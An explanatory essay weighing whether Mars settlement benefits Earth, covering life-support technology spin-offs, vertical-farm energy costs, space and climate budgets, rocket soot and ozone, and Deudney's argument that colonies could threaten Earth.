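The European Space Agency's research programme on closed-loop life support, MELiSSA, began in 1987, according to the MELiSSA Foundation. Its best-known use on Earth is at Concordia, a French-Italian research station 3,200 metres up on the Antarctic ice, where a winter crew of about 15 is cut off for nine months. The French company Firmus built a unit there that cleans grey water, the waste water from showers and laundry. The unit pushes the water through a ceramic filter and a series of finer membranes, then uses ultraviolet light to kill any remaining bacteria.

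Before sending the grey water unit to Antarctica, its designers ran a six-month trial with real shower water. Water Europe reports that the test unit recovered more than 93% of the water and met the hygiene standard through two simulated outbreaks of microbes. *Grey Water Recycling*, a presentation by Pierre Magnes for Firmus, reports that the unit at the station took in 6.2 million litres between 2005 and 2021 and returned 5.0 million, or 80%. More than 1,300 people used it without a health incident or a technical shutdown. ESA's *Water testing at Concordia* (2026) puts recycling at up to 85% of the station's wastewater. The crew washes in the recycled water and drinks melted snow.

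Concordia would probably have recycled its water in some form without a space programme. The environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, signed in Madrid in 1991, requires research stations to produce as little waste as possible. Recycling also saves energy. Melting enough snow there for a cubic metre of fresh water takes about 100 kilowatt-hours, while the unit uses between five and eight to clean a cubic metre of waste water. The space programme contributed a strict standard and years of testing, which may be why the unit has been so reliable.

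ESA has made less use of the grey water recycling unit. According to its *Grey water recycling unit critical items developments phase 1 Accommodation study*, nobody seriously pursued a version for spacecraft, mainly because there were no crewed projects to put it in, and the design stayed up to date largely because of its uses on Earth.

Other uses have been small. ESA's *Water treatment unit* (2014) describes a plant in a shipping container, powered by sun and wind, that removes nitrates from groundwater for 1,200 students at Kenitra in Morocco. Magnes reports that the Firmus system recovered 85% of the grey water from four rooms of a Monaco hotel, using only about one kilowatt-hour per cubic metre. At the Roland-Garros tennis tournament in 2021, it saved 30 cubic metres of drinking water, about 1% of an Olympic swimming pool, and Firmus needed an exemption from the French health authority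 to run it. By then the technology worked and used little energy, but regulations, plumbing and cheap tap water limited its use. Better life support for astronauts would not remove any of those obstacles.

Another MELiSSA component is a sterile reactor in which purple bacteria digest waste with no other microbes present. SEMiLLA IPStar (2020), the company that adapts MELiSSA technology for use on Earth, found this reactor "not financially realistic" for waste and worked with the University of Antwerp on an open pond instead. Sterility could be essential on a spacecraft, where a stray microbe might upset the crew's only supply, but a town can clean out a contaminated pond.

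### Purifiers, showers and a bankruptcy

The Microbial Check Valve is the NASA water device that has spread most widely. *NASA Technology Provided Alternative Water Purification Method for Domestic Use* (Sauer, Colombo and Dunk, 1995) traces it to the Space Shuttle's need for simple and safe drinking water. Water flows through a resin loaded with iodine, which kills microbes on contact and leaves enough iodine behind to keep the water safe (Space Foundation, *Microbial Check Valve*). The company that first adapted the valve for use on the ground had sold more than $10 million worth of purifiers by 1998, according to Illumin, a University of Southern California magazine.

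One improved unit went to Kendala, a Kurdish village in Iraq whose population fell from 1,000 to 150 when its deep well failed, according to ESA's *Advanced NASA Technology Supports Water Purification Efforts Worldwide*. The charity Concern for Kids installed the purifier in 2006 with help from NASA engineers. It mattered a great deal to the people who had stayed, but it is weaker as evidence for the transfer argument, because chlorine, ultraviolet lamps and ceramic filters also make water safe, and aid agencies were using all of them without Shuttle technology. Kendala probably lacked a donor and someone to do the installation.

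A better example is a water-saving shower designed by Mehrdad Mahdjoubi, a Swedish inventor. In 2012, as a design student at Lund University, he visited NASA's Johnson Space Center for a course on housing astronauts during a five-year stay on Mars. His shower starts with less than a gallon of water and recirculates it, checking its quality 20 times a second and discarding only the dirtiest water. The filter came from an American company, Argonide, which had developed it partly with NASA contracts. In NASA's *Space-Age Water Conservation* (2021), Mahdjoubi credits the visit with the idea: "Designing for Mars forces more creativity." His company had by then sold several thousand showers, mostly to hotels and property developers. By his account, the shower would not exist without the thought of Mars, but developing it did not require anyone to go there.

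NASA was also the first paying customer, in 2007, of Aquaporin, a Danish company that made filter membranes containing the proteins that carry water through living cells. This is an example of the lead-user argument, in which an agency with unusual needs buys a new product early. The company launched a filter for kitchen sinks in 2016, and by 2021 it had trials running in wastewater, brewing and kidney dialysis. Its chief executive told NASA that water companies take 9 to 13 years to adopt anything new, and that a firm that waited for them would go bankrupt. On 2 February 2026, Aquaporin (2026) announced that a Danish court had issued a bankruptcy order against it. It had spent the second half of 2025 looking for investors, partners or a buyer, and had found none who could provide enough money. NASA's purchases helped the company to start, but a lead user that buys a few membranes can't replace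 the mass market that a company needs later.

### The large schemes

The places that recycle water in bulk got their technology elsewhere. In the 1970s Orange County in California began purifying sewage and pumping it underground, partly to stop seawater from seeping into its wells. The county's present plant opened in 2008 and can now produce about 130 million gallons a day, or as much every fifteen minutes as Concordia's unit recovered in 17 years. Since 2003 Singapore has turned treated sewage into clean water called NEWater, mostly for factories, to depend less on the water it has long bought from Malaysia.

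Both rely on reverse osmosis, in which pumps force water through a membrane that holds back salt and almost everything else. The National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2017) traces the membranes to work by Reid and Breton in 1959 and by Loeb and Sourirajan in 1963. They wanted to remove salt from seawater. The US Department of the Interior had been funding desalination research since 1952, and its programme was "primarily responsible" for the development of reverse osmosis, according to *Government Involvement in Desalination*, a chapter in a 1988 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. WaterWorld's *FilmTec membrane separation pioneer and inventor dies* (2005) records that John Cadotte, who invented the membrane chemistry on which the industry was built, had earlier studied reverse osmosis membranes at a research institute under a government contract.

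Space agencies did make minor contributions. NASA's *Membrane-Based Washwater Recovery System* describes a unit from the 1980s and 1990s that recovered 95% of wash water for long missions and found commercial uses in laundries and car washes. But it combined existing kinds of membrane, including reverse osmosis, and Orange County was already treating sewage with such membranes before NASA's contractor began. The technology in the big plants came mainly from desalination.

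Orange County and Singapore were themselves lead users of water recycling. They urgently needed it before most other places did, they paid for early plants, and others copied them. Their plants also had to meet the requirements that matter on Earth, which were to treat huge volumes at low cost and produce water the public was willing to drink.

### What it costs to grow food under lamps

A vertical farm grows plants on stacked shelves under electric light, usually without soil. CNN (2020) credits NASA with first developing the method. NASA grew wheat, potatoes and lettuce this way in a sealed chamber in Florida from the late 1980s, and it paid for early research on lighting plants with LEDs. But growers in California were raising crops without soil in the 1930s, and LEDs became cheap because people wanted screens and light bulbs. Vertical farms would probably still have appeared without NASA,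 but a little later.

Indoor farms are attractive on Earth mainly because they save water. The German engineers cite an estimate that such farms need only 5% as much as ordinary fields. They have also designed a tower with 25 growing floors that would produce 13 tonnes of fresh food a day, and they ran a prototype space greenhouse in Antarctica. The main difficulty with growing food indoors is replacing sunlight.

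A good LED lamp gives out about 3 micromoles of usable light for each joule of electricity, which comes to 10.8 moles per kilowatt-hour. Plants turn a mole of light into at most about a gram of dry matter under good conditions. In wheat roughly half of that is grain. So

10.8 moles × 1 gram × ½ ≈ 5.4 grams of grain per kilowatt-hour,

and a kilogram of grain takes about 185 kilowatt-hours for the lamps alone. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity costs $18.50. Wheat from a field sells for about 25 cents a kilogram. Nor is this a sensible way to save water. A kilogram of wheat grown outdoors uses something like 1,500 litres, much of it rain, and desalinating that much seawater would take only about 5 kilowatt-hours.

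About three-quarters of a kilogram of grain a day has enough calories for an adult to live on. Growing that for 8.2 billion people under lamps, instead of with natural sunlight and rain, would use some 400,000 terawatt-hours a year, about 13 times all the electricity the world now generates. For a single Martian settler, the same diet needs a steady supply of just under 6 kilowatts. That is a lot of power, but a colony that has to live without Earth may well choose lamps, because sunlight on Mars is less than half as strong as on Earth and a transparent greenhouse would have to hold in air against a near-vacuum. Settlers would be using energy to avoid shipping mass.

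Lettuce is easier because it is about 95% water. Growing a kilogram takes some 5 kilowatt-hours for light, and perhaps twice that including cooling and drying the air. Shoppers pay several dollars a kilogram, so growing it indoors can be profitable. This is why vertical farms mostly sell salad, but salad has hardly any calories. If the German tower grew only lettuce, its 13 tonnes a day would meet the calorie needs of fewer than 800 people.

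Indoor farms have struggled commercially even with salad greens. AeroFarms, an American pioneer, filed for bankruptcy protection in June 2023 and emerged a few months later. Bowery Farming, which investors had valued at $2.3 billion in 2021, closed in November 2024. Plenty, which had raised nearly $1 billion, filed in March 2025 and emerged as a smaller company focused on strawberries. Electricity bills, expensive buildings and rising interest rates all hurt these firms, as did competition from ordinary greenhouses, which grew similar leaves mostly by sunlight. Indoor farms may still do well in deserts, in the far north, or wherever electricity becomes very cheap, but they will not soon replace wheat fields.

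### Causes that recycling does not reach

A life-support engineer has to deal with the carbon dioxide that people breathe out, about a kilogram per person per day. Worldwide, burning fossil fuels releases more than 12 kilograms of it per person per day. Settlers on Mars would never face the problem of fossil fuel emissions, since they would have no coal or oil to burn and no free oxygen to burn them in. They would also have no forests to clear for cattle, and such clearing is among the main causes of species loss on Earth.

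Closed-loop research is most relevant to Earth's ecological crises where it deals with nitrogen and phosphorus. Researchers have grown dwarf tomatoes on nutrients recovered from synthetic urine, and ESA is helping SEMiLLA with a project in Amsterdam to recover nutrients from sewage for vertical farms. If cities did this widely, farmers would need less new fertiliser and rivers would be cleaner. But recovering nutrients from sewage would not capture most of the excess nitrogen, which runs off fields.

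Incentives differ even more than materials. Settlers on Mars would have to live with their own waste, because anyone who pollutes a habitat's water supply will soon drink from it. On Earth, a farmer whose fertiliser drains into a river pays nothing for the fish it kills downstream, and in most countries a power station pays little or nothing for the warming it causes. Only laws, taxes and agreements between countries can hold polluters responsible for this damage. Where these are missing, even efficient equipment may sit unused or, like the irrigation systems the German team mentions, lead people to use more of the resource it was meant to save. Living in a habitat might teach people to think in closed loops, as Cockell hopes, but people on Earth would still have to pass the laws.

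### Paying for the technology directly

A government that wants cleaner water on Earth could fund water research directly, and the history of reverse osmosis suggests that this can work extremely well. The American desalination programme cost about $900 million in 1985 prices over its 30 years, according to Water & Wastes Digest. That is roughly $2.1 billion in 2018 prices, less than a fifth of what civil space programmes spent on human spaceflight that year alone. The comparison favours direct funding because it uses a programme that succeeded, and because human spaceflight has benefits besides technology. But nobody has found a product of crewed life support that does nearly as much for the world's water as reverse osmosis.

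Besson (2022), in *Artificial Closed Ecosystems, Life Support Systems & Industrial Ecology*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Lausanne, argues that research on closed ecosystems for space would be worth doing even if no long missions ever took place, and expects companies to develop the components anyway because they are useful on Earth. The German engineers want to build a sealed test habitat for a crew of 4 to 12, with interchangeable sections for testing different ways of recycling air, water and waste. They argue that engineers can't achieve full self-reliance by developing each device separately and have to test everything together, with people inside. That is a good reason to build the habitat, but it would stand on Earth and could yield most of its benefits there without any launches.

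Defenders of the space route reply that extreme requirements lead to designs that ordinary markets and research programmes would never fund. Nobody in 1958 would have paid $100 a watt for electricity on a rooftop. A water company asked to improve the shower would probably have made a nozzle that used less water, whereas the idea of reusing the same few litres came from designing for Mars. Direct funding can also be unreliable, and a technology that a crew depends on might be harder to abandon. The American desalination programme received more than $100 million in its best year, 1967, but only about $7 million after a cut in 1974. The federal government later chose three towns for demonstration plants, then withdrew the money in 1981, and the plants were never finished.

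The reply is strongest where uses in space and on Earth have nearly the same requirements. Both needed a lightweight solar panel that would work for years without maintenance, and once somebody had made one, others could make it cheaper. The reply is weaker where people on Earth have to remove the extreme requirement, as SEMiLLA did with the sterile reactor. Some places on Earth also impose extreme requirements. Submarines, Antarctic bases, small islands and desert cities all have to manage with little, and most can test equipment, repair it and order spare parts without waiting 26 months for a launch window. Space budgets also depend on politics, as the German team acknowledges.

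Much of this argument depends on whether the money could be spent elsewhere. If a legislature will fund a Mars programme but would never vote the same sum for sewage, any useful filter the programme produces is a bonus. Programme managers can increase this benefit at little cost by involving water utilities and farmers at the design stage and preferring components that people could maintain in a village as well as in a Mars habitat. The German engineers recommend joint research programmes of this kind, which would be worth having even if nobody ever settles on Mars.

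## The case for spending on Earth first

Even if a Mars programme had useful by-products, the same money might do more good elsewhere. Ecological harm is already happening, while a colony that could survive without Earth is decades away at best. Many critics of settlement therefore argue that additional money, engineering and political effort will do more good on Earth.

The strongest version of this argument comes from Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, who thinks settling space would be enormously valuable. In *The Ethics of Outer Space*, Baum (2016) estimates that solar collectors surrounding the Sun could power a civilisation a billion times larger than Earth can support. Collectors around a billion stars would raise that to about 10^18 times. Stars will also shine for some 100,000 times longer than Earth stays habitable, which brings the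 total to 10^23.

Baum still puts settlement second, because a civilisation can begin settling space in any later century as long as it doesn't collapse first. Even someone whose only aim was to fill the galaxy with people should therefore work first on nuclear war, pandemics, global warming and other threats to civilisation on Earth. Baum allows for exceptions, and accepts that nobody can yet estimate the cost-effectiveness of settling space precisely.

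Timing strengthens the case for spending on Earth first. Suppose two projects cost the same and each would cut the yearly risk of extinction by the same amount once finished, but one takes five years and the other takes a hundred. The quicker project would give 95 years of protection before the slower one gave any. Some ecological losses are also permanent, whereas Mars will still be available to colonise in a century.

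Earth-first spending could go to causes other than ecology. Puumala, Sivula and Lehto (2023), in *Moving to Mars*, name several cheaper ways to reduce the risk of extinction: research on global catastrophes, food security, pandemic readiness and asteroid deflection. An opinion article in Scientific American, *Mars Can Wait. Questions Surround Settlements on Other Worlds*, has a similar list and adds global peace. Neither list includes cutting emissions or protecting species. On Ord's rough estimates, climate change accounts for a small part of total existential risk, so a donor who cared only about extinction might move money from Mars to vaccines rather than to forests. The Earth-first argument favours ecological work much more clearly if we also count suffering and losses short of extinction, as most people would.

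### Never, not now, and not with public money

Critics draw different conclusions from the cost of Mars. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *I don't think humans should go to Mars. Here's why* rejects the idea outright because a colony would take a "comically large" amount of time and money that people could spend on Earth's problems. But opportunity costs change as governments complete the best projects on Earth and rockets get cheaper. Anyone who thinks humans should never settle Mars needs another kind of reason, such as Stoner's concern for science or a fear that settlements would cause wars.

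Settlement advocates find it easy to mock the claim that humans will never live in space. *Critique of A City on Mars*, from the National Space Society, likens an article called "Why We'll Never Live in Space" to one that might have been written 70,000 years ago about why humans would never live outside Africa. The comparison doesn't address the argument that settlement should wait. It also overlooks that the people who left Africa had breathable air where they arrived, which settlers on Mars would not.

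"Not now" is the more common view among philosophers who have doubts about Mars. Konrad Szocik's answer to whether humans should go, given in the title of a 2019 paper, was "Yes, but not now and not in the near future". In *The Need for Forbearance in Space Settlement*, Schwartz (2020) defends a duty in principle to settle space for long-term survival. For the foreseeable future, however, Schwartz expects settlements to be ineffective at protecting humanity and would put scientific exploration first. Schwartz also thinks that settlers and their descendants would be at risk of exploitation, and that settlement would be wrong if it reduced people's freedom to decide whether to have children.

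The ecologist Kelly Weinersmith and her husband Zach, an illustrator, planned to write a book about how space settlement was near. Their research changed their minds, and *A City on Mars* (2023) argues for waiting. In Henry Wismayer's essay *The Mars Delusion* (Noema, June 2026), Kelly Weinersmith explains their alternative, "wait-and-go-big". Astronauts would first run long biological and technical trials at an international station on the Moon, then set up a similar outpost on Mars, and only later build a large settlement. Reproduction scares her most, because nobody knows whether women could safely give birth on Mars.

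The need to study reproduction is a good reason to delay settlement even if money is plentiful. Researchers would have to raise several generations of animals in low gravity, and later some children, and more money would not make them grow up faster. A crash programme started today would spend most of its money before the results came in. However, "wait-and-go-big" is itself an expensive space programme. The Weinersmiths and a cautious advocate of settlement might agree on most of what to fund in the next ten years.

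Wismayer's own criticism is less about budgets than about the planet and the people who want to live there. Wismayer describes Mars as lethal and also dull, after finding mostly sand and rubble in the photographs from NASA's Perseverance rover. Wismayer also argues that treating settlement as humanity's destiny lets advocates pass over its dangers. The essay notes that in February 2026 Musk, the best-known advocate of a Martian city, said SpaceX would concentrate on the Moon because "the Moon is faster". He thus accepted a delay in settling Mars, though not for the critics' reasons.

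The essay presents the opposing view through Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer and president of the Mars Society, who thinks such critics miss the big picture. He traces human conflict to the belief that there isn't enough for everyone, and hopes that a new frontier would disprove it. He also expects that, once governments and companies have funded its start, the colony would support itself mainly by selling inventions to Earth. If so, its opportunity cost would shrink over time. But inventors can already work on Earth, where they are close to laboratories and customers and don't have to produce breathable air.

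Four years after "not now", Szocik challenged the critics in a different way. In *Why space exploitation may provide sustainable development*, Szocik and Reiss (2023) doubt that people will cut their consumption in time, because companies profit from it and habits change slowly. If that is right, spending more on persuading people may achieve little, and the opportunity cost of going to Mars is lower than it looks. Szocik and Reiss still want urgent action on climate change, and concede that asteroid mining won't help with it any time soon. Puumala and colleagues think that settlements able to relieve Earth's environment are many decades or even centuries away, which is too late for the present crisis. The pessimism also applies to Mars, since a society too short-sighted to cut its consumption is unlikely to support a colony for a hundred years.

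In *The Future of Spaceflight*, a 2024 speech, the astronomer Martin Rees is happy for people to go to Mars as long as taxpayers don't pay. He argues that robots will soon explore nearly as well as people, and they don't need air, food or a return trip. He says a crewed NASA mission could cost a trillion dollars, because NASA became very cautious after losing two Space Shuttles. Privately funded volunteers could accept more risk and go more cheaply, and might have a base there by 2100. But Rees calls it a "dangerous delusion" to think that space offers an escape from Earth's problems.

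The trillion-dollar figure is probably too high. Puumala and colleagues cite a 2017 calculation that a private company could land a crew for about $30 billion, though a settlement would need many more flights at every launch window. Public and private spending also overlap. NASA's 2026 budget includes $2.0 billion for Moon landers, one of which is a version of Starship. Rees's position does not strictly support ecological spending, because a government that cancelled its Mars programme might cut taxes instead.

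### How large the budgets are

The Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, counted about $1.9 trillion of climate finance worldwide in 2023, including loans and private investment. A group of economists advising the UN climate talks estimated that $6.3 trillion to $6.7 trillion a year would be needed by 2030. For nature conservation, the Paulson Institute and its partners estimated that spending was $124 billion to $143 billion in 2019 and that $722 billion to $967 billion a year would be needed by 2030. The NASA figures below come from *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026), an article for the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space science. The Mars figure is the total for the Mars projects Kiraly lists and omits some others, such as the Perseverance rover.

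| Purpose | Billions of dollars a year |
| --- | --- |
| Mars projects in Kiraly's list, 2026 | 0.9 |
| NASA Earth science, 2026 | 2.2 |
| SpaceX's research and development for Starship, 2025 | 3.0 |
| NASA in total, 2026 | 27.5 |
| Nature conservation, 2019 | 124–143 |
| Nature conservation, estimated need by 2030 | 722–967 |
| Climate finance, 2023 | 1,900 |
| Climate finance, estimated need by 2030 | 6,300–6,700 |

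The gap in climate finance is at least $4.4 trillion a year. The money spent on Kiraly's Mars projects and Starship together would fill less than 0.1% of it, and NASA's entire budget would fill about 0.6%. A colony would cost far more than anyone spends on Mars now, but even one that cost $5 trillion over 50 years would need $100 billion a year, a little over 2% of the gap.

Defenders of spaceflight reply that societies spend much more on things that do nothing for human survival. Americans spent about $150 billion on their pets in 2024. Governments also make the ecological crises worse by subsidising fossil fuels. The International Monetary Fund put direct subsidies at $1.3 trillion in 2022, when fuel prices were high. This is a good answer to anyone who blames Mars spending for the shortage of climate money, but it doesn't show that money for Mars is well spent.

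A billion dollars is negligible in the world's energy budget, but it can matter a great deal in a small field. It is more than three times what NASA will spend in 2026 on NEO Surveyor, a telescope for finding dangerous asteroids, and nearly half of NASA's budget for Earth science. Spending on Mars is therefore most likely to compete with spending on Earth inside a space agency.

### NASA's Earth science and the money for Mars

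In May 2025 the White House asked Congress to cut NASA's budget for fiscal year 2026 by about $6 billion, or 24%. The request still included $7 billion for lunar exploration and $1 billion for Mars programmes, according to Universe Today's *The White House Releases its 2026 Budget Request for NASA*. The Mars money was for new work towards sending people there, and NewsNation's *Proposed NASA budget focuses on Mars* presents the cuts to space science and Earth science as the way to fund it. The White House asked for $1.03 billion for Earth science, $1.12 billion less than Congress eventually provided. That difference is close to the $1 billion requested for Mars, which suggests, but does not establish, that Earth science would have paid for Mars.

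That is only partly right. The request would have shrunk NASA by billions of dollars, so most of the savings would have left the agency. It also cancelled robotic missions to Mars, including two orbiters and the plan to bring back rocks that Perseverance had collected. According to *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026), Russ Vought, who now runs the White House budget office, had proposed cutting space science by nearly half as early as 2022. The White House would probably have tried to cut Earth science even with no Mars programme to fund. Still, it chose to add money for Mars and take money from Earth science, as critics of Mars spending fear.

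Congress refused and instead passed a compromise bill, by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, which the president signed on 23 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The law gave Earth science $2.15 billion, cut NASA's overall science budget by only 1%, and required the agency to spend no less than the stated amount on each science division. It also provided $110 million for technology for future Mars missions but ended the existing sample-return programme.

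A separate law from 2025 had already given NASA $10 billion over several years, mostly for human spaceflight and including $700 million for a Mars communications orbiter. Kiraly thinks this extra money let Congress protect science without cutting other programmes. If so, funding human spaceflight generously helped Earth science in this case. The dispute still did lasting damage, because roughly 4,000 people left NASA under a resignation scheme in 2025 and restoring the budget doesn't replace their experience.

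On 3 April 2026 the White House again proposed cutting NASA's budget. Its request for fiscal 2027 would cut the agency by 23% and science by 46%, while raising the exploration budget, which pays for human missions, by 9% to $8.5 billion. Dreier and colleagues at the Planetary Society had to identify the missions that would end by looking for lines missing from the budget. They counted 53, including 16 Earth science missions such as OCO-2 and OCO-3, which measure carbon dioxide, and Aura, which monitors the ozone layer. The list again includes Mars missions, and Perseverance would lose half its operating money, so the request favours sending people into space over studying Earth or Mars.

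Congress has not yet settled the 2027 budget, and current funding runs out on 11 December. On 12 November, a Senate subcommittee proposed $24.9 billion for NASA (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). Unlike the House's proposal, the Senate's would modestly raise NASA's science budget (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The Senate majority's summary of its bill also names Mars as an eventual destination, so the majority evidently sees no need to choose between Mars and science.

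### Where investors' money would have gone

SpaceX's share sale in June 2026 raised about $75 billion, more than 30 times NASA's yearly budget for Earth science. Very little of the money raised would otherwise have gone to ecological work. Clean energy receives about $2.2 trillion of the roughly $29 trillion the world invests each year. If the buyers had spread their $75 billion in the same proportions, about $6 billion would have gone to clean energy and hardly any to restoring wetlands, which earns investors no return. The true figure is probably lower, because buyers of shares in a rocket and AI company would mostly have bought other technology shares instead.

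Much the same is true of engineers. About 35 million people work in clean energy, so if every engineer at SpaceX joined them, the workforce would grow by at most about 0.1%. A few exceptional teams might make a difference out of proportion to their size, but nobody has shown that work on Mars is keeping such people away from climate work.

Space projects and ecological repair more plausibly compete for large personal fortunes, because one person can redirect billions. Yet Jeff Bezos funds the rocket company Blue Origin and has also pledged $10 billion to a fund for climate and nature. A government that wanted more money for ecological repair could tax such fortunes however their owners spent them.

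### Exhaust in the stratosphere

Colonising Mars would also harm Earth's environment directly, because every ship would have to launch through the atmosphere. Carbon dioxide is the smaller concern. A Starship launch burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, which produces about 2,750 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so 6,000 launches a year would add less than 0.05% to the world's emissions from fossil fuels.

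Soot is more serious because rockets release it in the stratosphere, the layer that contains most of the ozone. Rain washes a lorry's soot out of the air within days or weeks, but the stratosphere has no rain, so soot stays there for years, absorbing sunlight and heating the air around it. In 2022 Robert Ryan, Eloise Marais and colleagues calculated that soot from rockets warms the climate about 500 times as much as the same mass from aircraft and ground sources. The extra heat in the stratosphere speeds up reactions that destroy ozone and alters the winds that carry ozone around the planet. Chlorine from solid-fuel boosters also destroys ozone directly, as do the nitrogen oxides that form around a spacecraft as it re-enters the atmosphere.

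In 2022, Christopher Maloney and colleagues modelled the effects of rockets releasing 10,000 tonnes of soot a year, about ten times the amount at the time. In their model, parts of the stratosphere warmed by 0.5 to 2°C, and June ozone over the North Pole fell by up to 4%. In 2025, Laura Revell and colleagues estimated that 2,040 launches a year by 2030 would reduce global ozone by 0.29%, and 884 would reduce it by 0.17%. The ozone layer is still about 2% thinner than it was before industrial chemicals damaged it, so the higher figure would add about a seventh to the remaining damage. However, much of the modelled loss came from chlorine in solid fuel, which Starship does not use.

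How many launches would a colony need? Scientific American gives an estimate that settling a million people within a century would take about 7,000 passenger flights and more than 50,000 cargo flights for food alone. That averages 570 ships a year, or some 1,200 in each launch window. Each would also need refuelling in Earth orbit. If that took between five and ten tanker flights per ship, the total would be

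570 × 6 ≈ 3,400 to 570 × 11 ≈ 6,300 launches a year,

against just over 300 launches to orbit by all countries in 2025. Settlers who grew their own food from the start would need far fewer. But the passenger ships and their tankers would still account for some 420 to 770 launches a year, before anyone had sent a single machine.

Nobody has good measurements of how much soot Starship would leave in the stratosphere. If it produces one gram per kilogram of propellant, a twentieth of what is often assumed for kerosene rockets, and burns half of its 4,600 tonnes of propellant in the stratosphere or above, each launch would leave 2.3 tonnes of soot there. The full programme would then leave between about 8,000 and 14,500 tonnes a year, close to the amount in Maloney's model. The real figure could be several times higher or lower. The damage would be temporary, since soot settles out of the stratosphere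 within a few years once launches stop, but a colony that depended on those launches could not easily stop them.

### Watching Earth from orbit

Rockets also launch the satellites that show how the planet is changing. More than half of the measurements that climate scientists consider essential, including sea level and the extent of polar ice, rely at least partly on satellites. Satellites can also find methane leaks that gas pipeline operators have missed. In The Cambridge Student's *In Conversation with Lord Martin Rees*, Rees suggests that an international body could use satellites to check whether countries are keeping their promises to cut carbon dioxide. NASA's Earth science costs a little over $2 billion a year and is probably among the best value for money in spaceflight.

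None of this requires settling Mars, though the ambition to get there may have helped indirectly. Musk founded SpaceX with Mars in mind, and according to Wismayer the company has cut the price of reaching orbit from more than $54,000 a kilogram on the Space Shuttle in the 1980s to around $1,500. Cheaper launches let scientists put up more and larger instruments. But companies that launch communications satellites also want low prices, and would keep paying for better rockets even if SpaceX gave up on Mars.

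## The case that settling space would itself endanger humanity

Some scholars think settling space would lower humanity's odds of survival even if it were free, because people on separate worlds would have both the means and the motives to destroy one another. Objections based on cost and delay are reasons to put off a colony, but they allow that having one could make humanity safer.

### Deudney's *Dark Skies*

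The fullest statement of this view is *Dark Skies* (2020) by Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University. Deudney wants people to stay on Earth for at least a few centuries and possibly for ever, according to Fenwick's *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (2022).

Much of the argument concerns asteroids. Deudney (2023), in *The Dawn of the Age of DART*, treats NASA's 2022 deflection test as the start of a technology that people could use to push asteroids away from Earth, move them to where miners want them, or aim them at an enemy. The equipment would be much the same for all three. In the early 1960s two American writers, Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox, proposed "planetoid bombs" as the ultimate deterrent. Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro later argued that somebody was more likely to misuse the technology than to need it against a natural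 impact, and they urged delay in developing it.

Gravity makes such rocks destructive. Anything that falls to Earth from far away arrives at 11.2 kilometres per second or more, so each kilogram carries at least

½ × (11,200 m/s)² ≈ 63 million joules,

which is fifteen times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs released about as much energy as 100 million megatons of TNT. All the nuclear weapons built since 1945 come to about 13,000 megatons.

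Deudney doubts that one country on Earth would drop a large asteroid on another, because the soot and dust would ruin the attacker's climate too. This would not deter a self-sustaining colony, because its people could live through the ruin of Earth, which is also what would make the colony useful as insurance.

A space colony might have reasons to attack Earth. Settlers and people on Earth could compete for resources and good locations, and no single government could easily rule them both. Their bodies and values would grow more different, partly through genetic engineering, until each side saw the other as alien. Earth's stronger gravity would put it at a disadvantage, since lifting a kilogram away from Earth takes about five times as much energy as lifting one away from Mars. Fear of attack could then push Earth into a worldwide totalitarian government. Fenwick reports a further worry of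 Deudney's, that nobody on Earth could stop a distant colony from building a dangerous artificial intelligence.

Deudney still favours space activity that serves Earth, especially nuclear security and environmental protection, as a review in Centauri Dreams notes. He also suggests that countries build scientific bases on the Moon together, and that all the leading spacefaring states jointly carry out any asteroid deflection tests.

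### Would anyone throw an asteroid?

Asteroids would make poor weapons. Founders Pledge's *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* (2024), an analysis for philanthropists, argues that defence is easier than attack, because an attacker has to hit Earth while a defender only has to make the asteroid miss. Suppose one is heading for the centre of Earth and will arrive in ten years. Shifting its path by Earth's radius takes a change in speed of roughly

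6,400 km ÷ 10 years ≈ 2 centimetres per second.

An attacker who starts with an asteroid that would have passed a million kilometres from Earth must change its speed by about 3 metres per second, some 160 times the change a defender with early warning needs, and must also aim it accurately. These figures ignore the way orbits magnify small changes, which helps both sides. But the defender's advantage depends on early warning. With only three months left, the defender would need a change of about 80 centimetres per second, which may be impossible for a large asteroid.

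Asteroids are also slow, which makes it hard to bargain by threatening to destroy a city with one. The dispute may have changed completely in the several months before it hits. A RAND Corporation study cited by Founders Pledge concluded that asteroid weapons might be "of only academic interest" to countries with nuclear arsenals. A civilisation that could steer large asteroids could probably also build energy beams that strike at the speed of light.

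This is a good answer to the fear of asteroids but only a partial answer to Deudney. If Martians had better weapons than asteroids, Earth would be in more danger. Founders Pledge accepts that settlements might make someone more willing to destroy Earth, but considers it equally plausible that Earth would remain politically divided, and that Martians would quarrel with only some countries or would want to capture Earth's resources intact.

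Giving up on Mars would not prevent the development of asteroid-deflection technology, because Earth needs it for protection against natural asteroids. A colony would add a group of people who could use the technology against Earth and survive.

### Earth against Mars

In an early war, the colony would be in far more danger than Earth. Its people would live in sealed buildings that an ordinary missile could puncture, and until they could make everything they needed, a blockade alone would kill them. Ships would take months to travel between the planets, which would make a surprise attack difficult and leave time to negotiate. If Earth destroyed the colony, the settlers' deaths would be a terrible loss, but humanity's odds of survival would be roughly what they were before anyone left.

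A more immediate danger is that a race for territory in space could lead to war between countries on Earth. Deudney notes that analysts are already war-gaming conflicts with China over icy craters on the Moon. A few bases could cause such a dispute, long before any colony could protect anyone. If rivalry in space raised Ord's one-in-sixty figure for war between great powers by 2%, it would add about 3 in 10,000 to the total risk. Attempting a colony with a 30% chance of success might reduce risk by the same amount in its first century. Both figures are illustrative, but they show that a modest political side effect could cancel out a colony's protection.

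A joint Mars programme might instead reduce the risk of conflict by keeping rivals talking. American and Russian crews went on sharing the International Space Station after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Deudney's advice to make space activity cooperative and keep its military uses to a minimum is therefore sound whether or not he is right that colonies would endanger humanity.

Deudney's advice to stay on Earth for centuries is harder to defend. Someone would have to stop every government and company from leaving, and Fenwick objects that Deudney says too little about the coercion this would take. A power strong enough to enforce the ban might closely resemble the world government Deudney fears.

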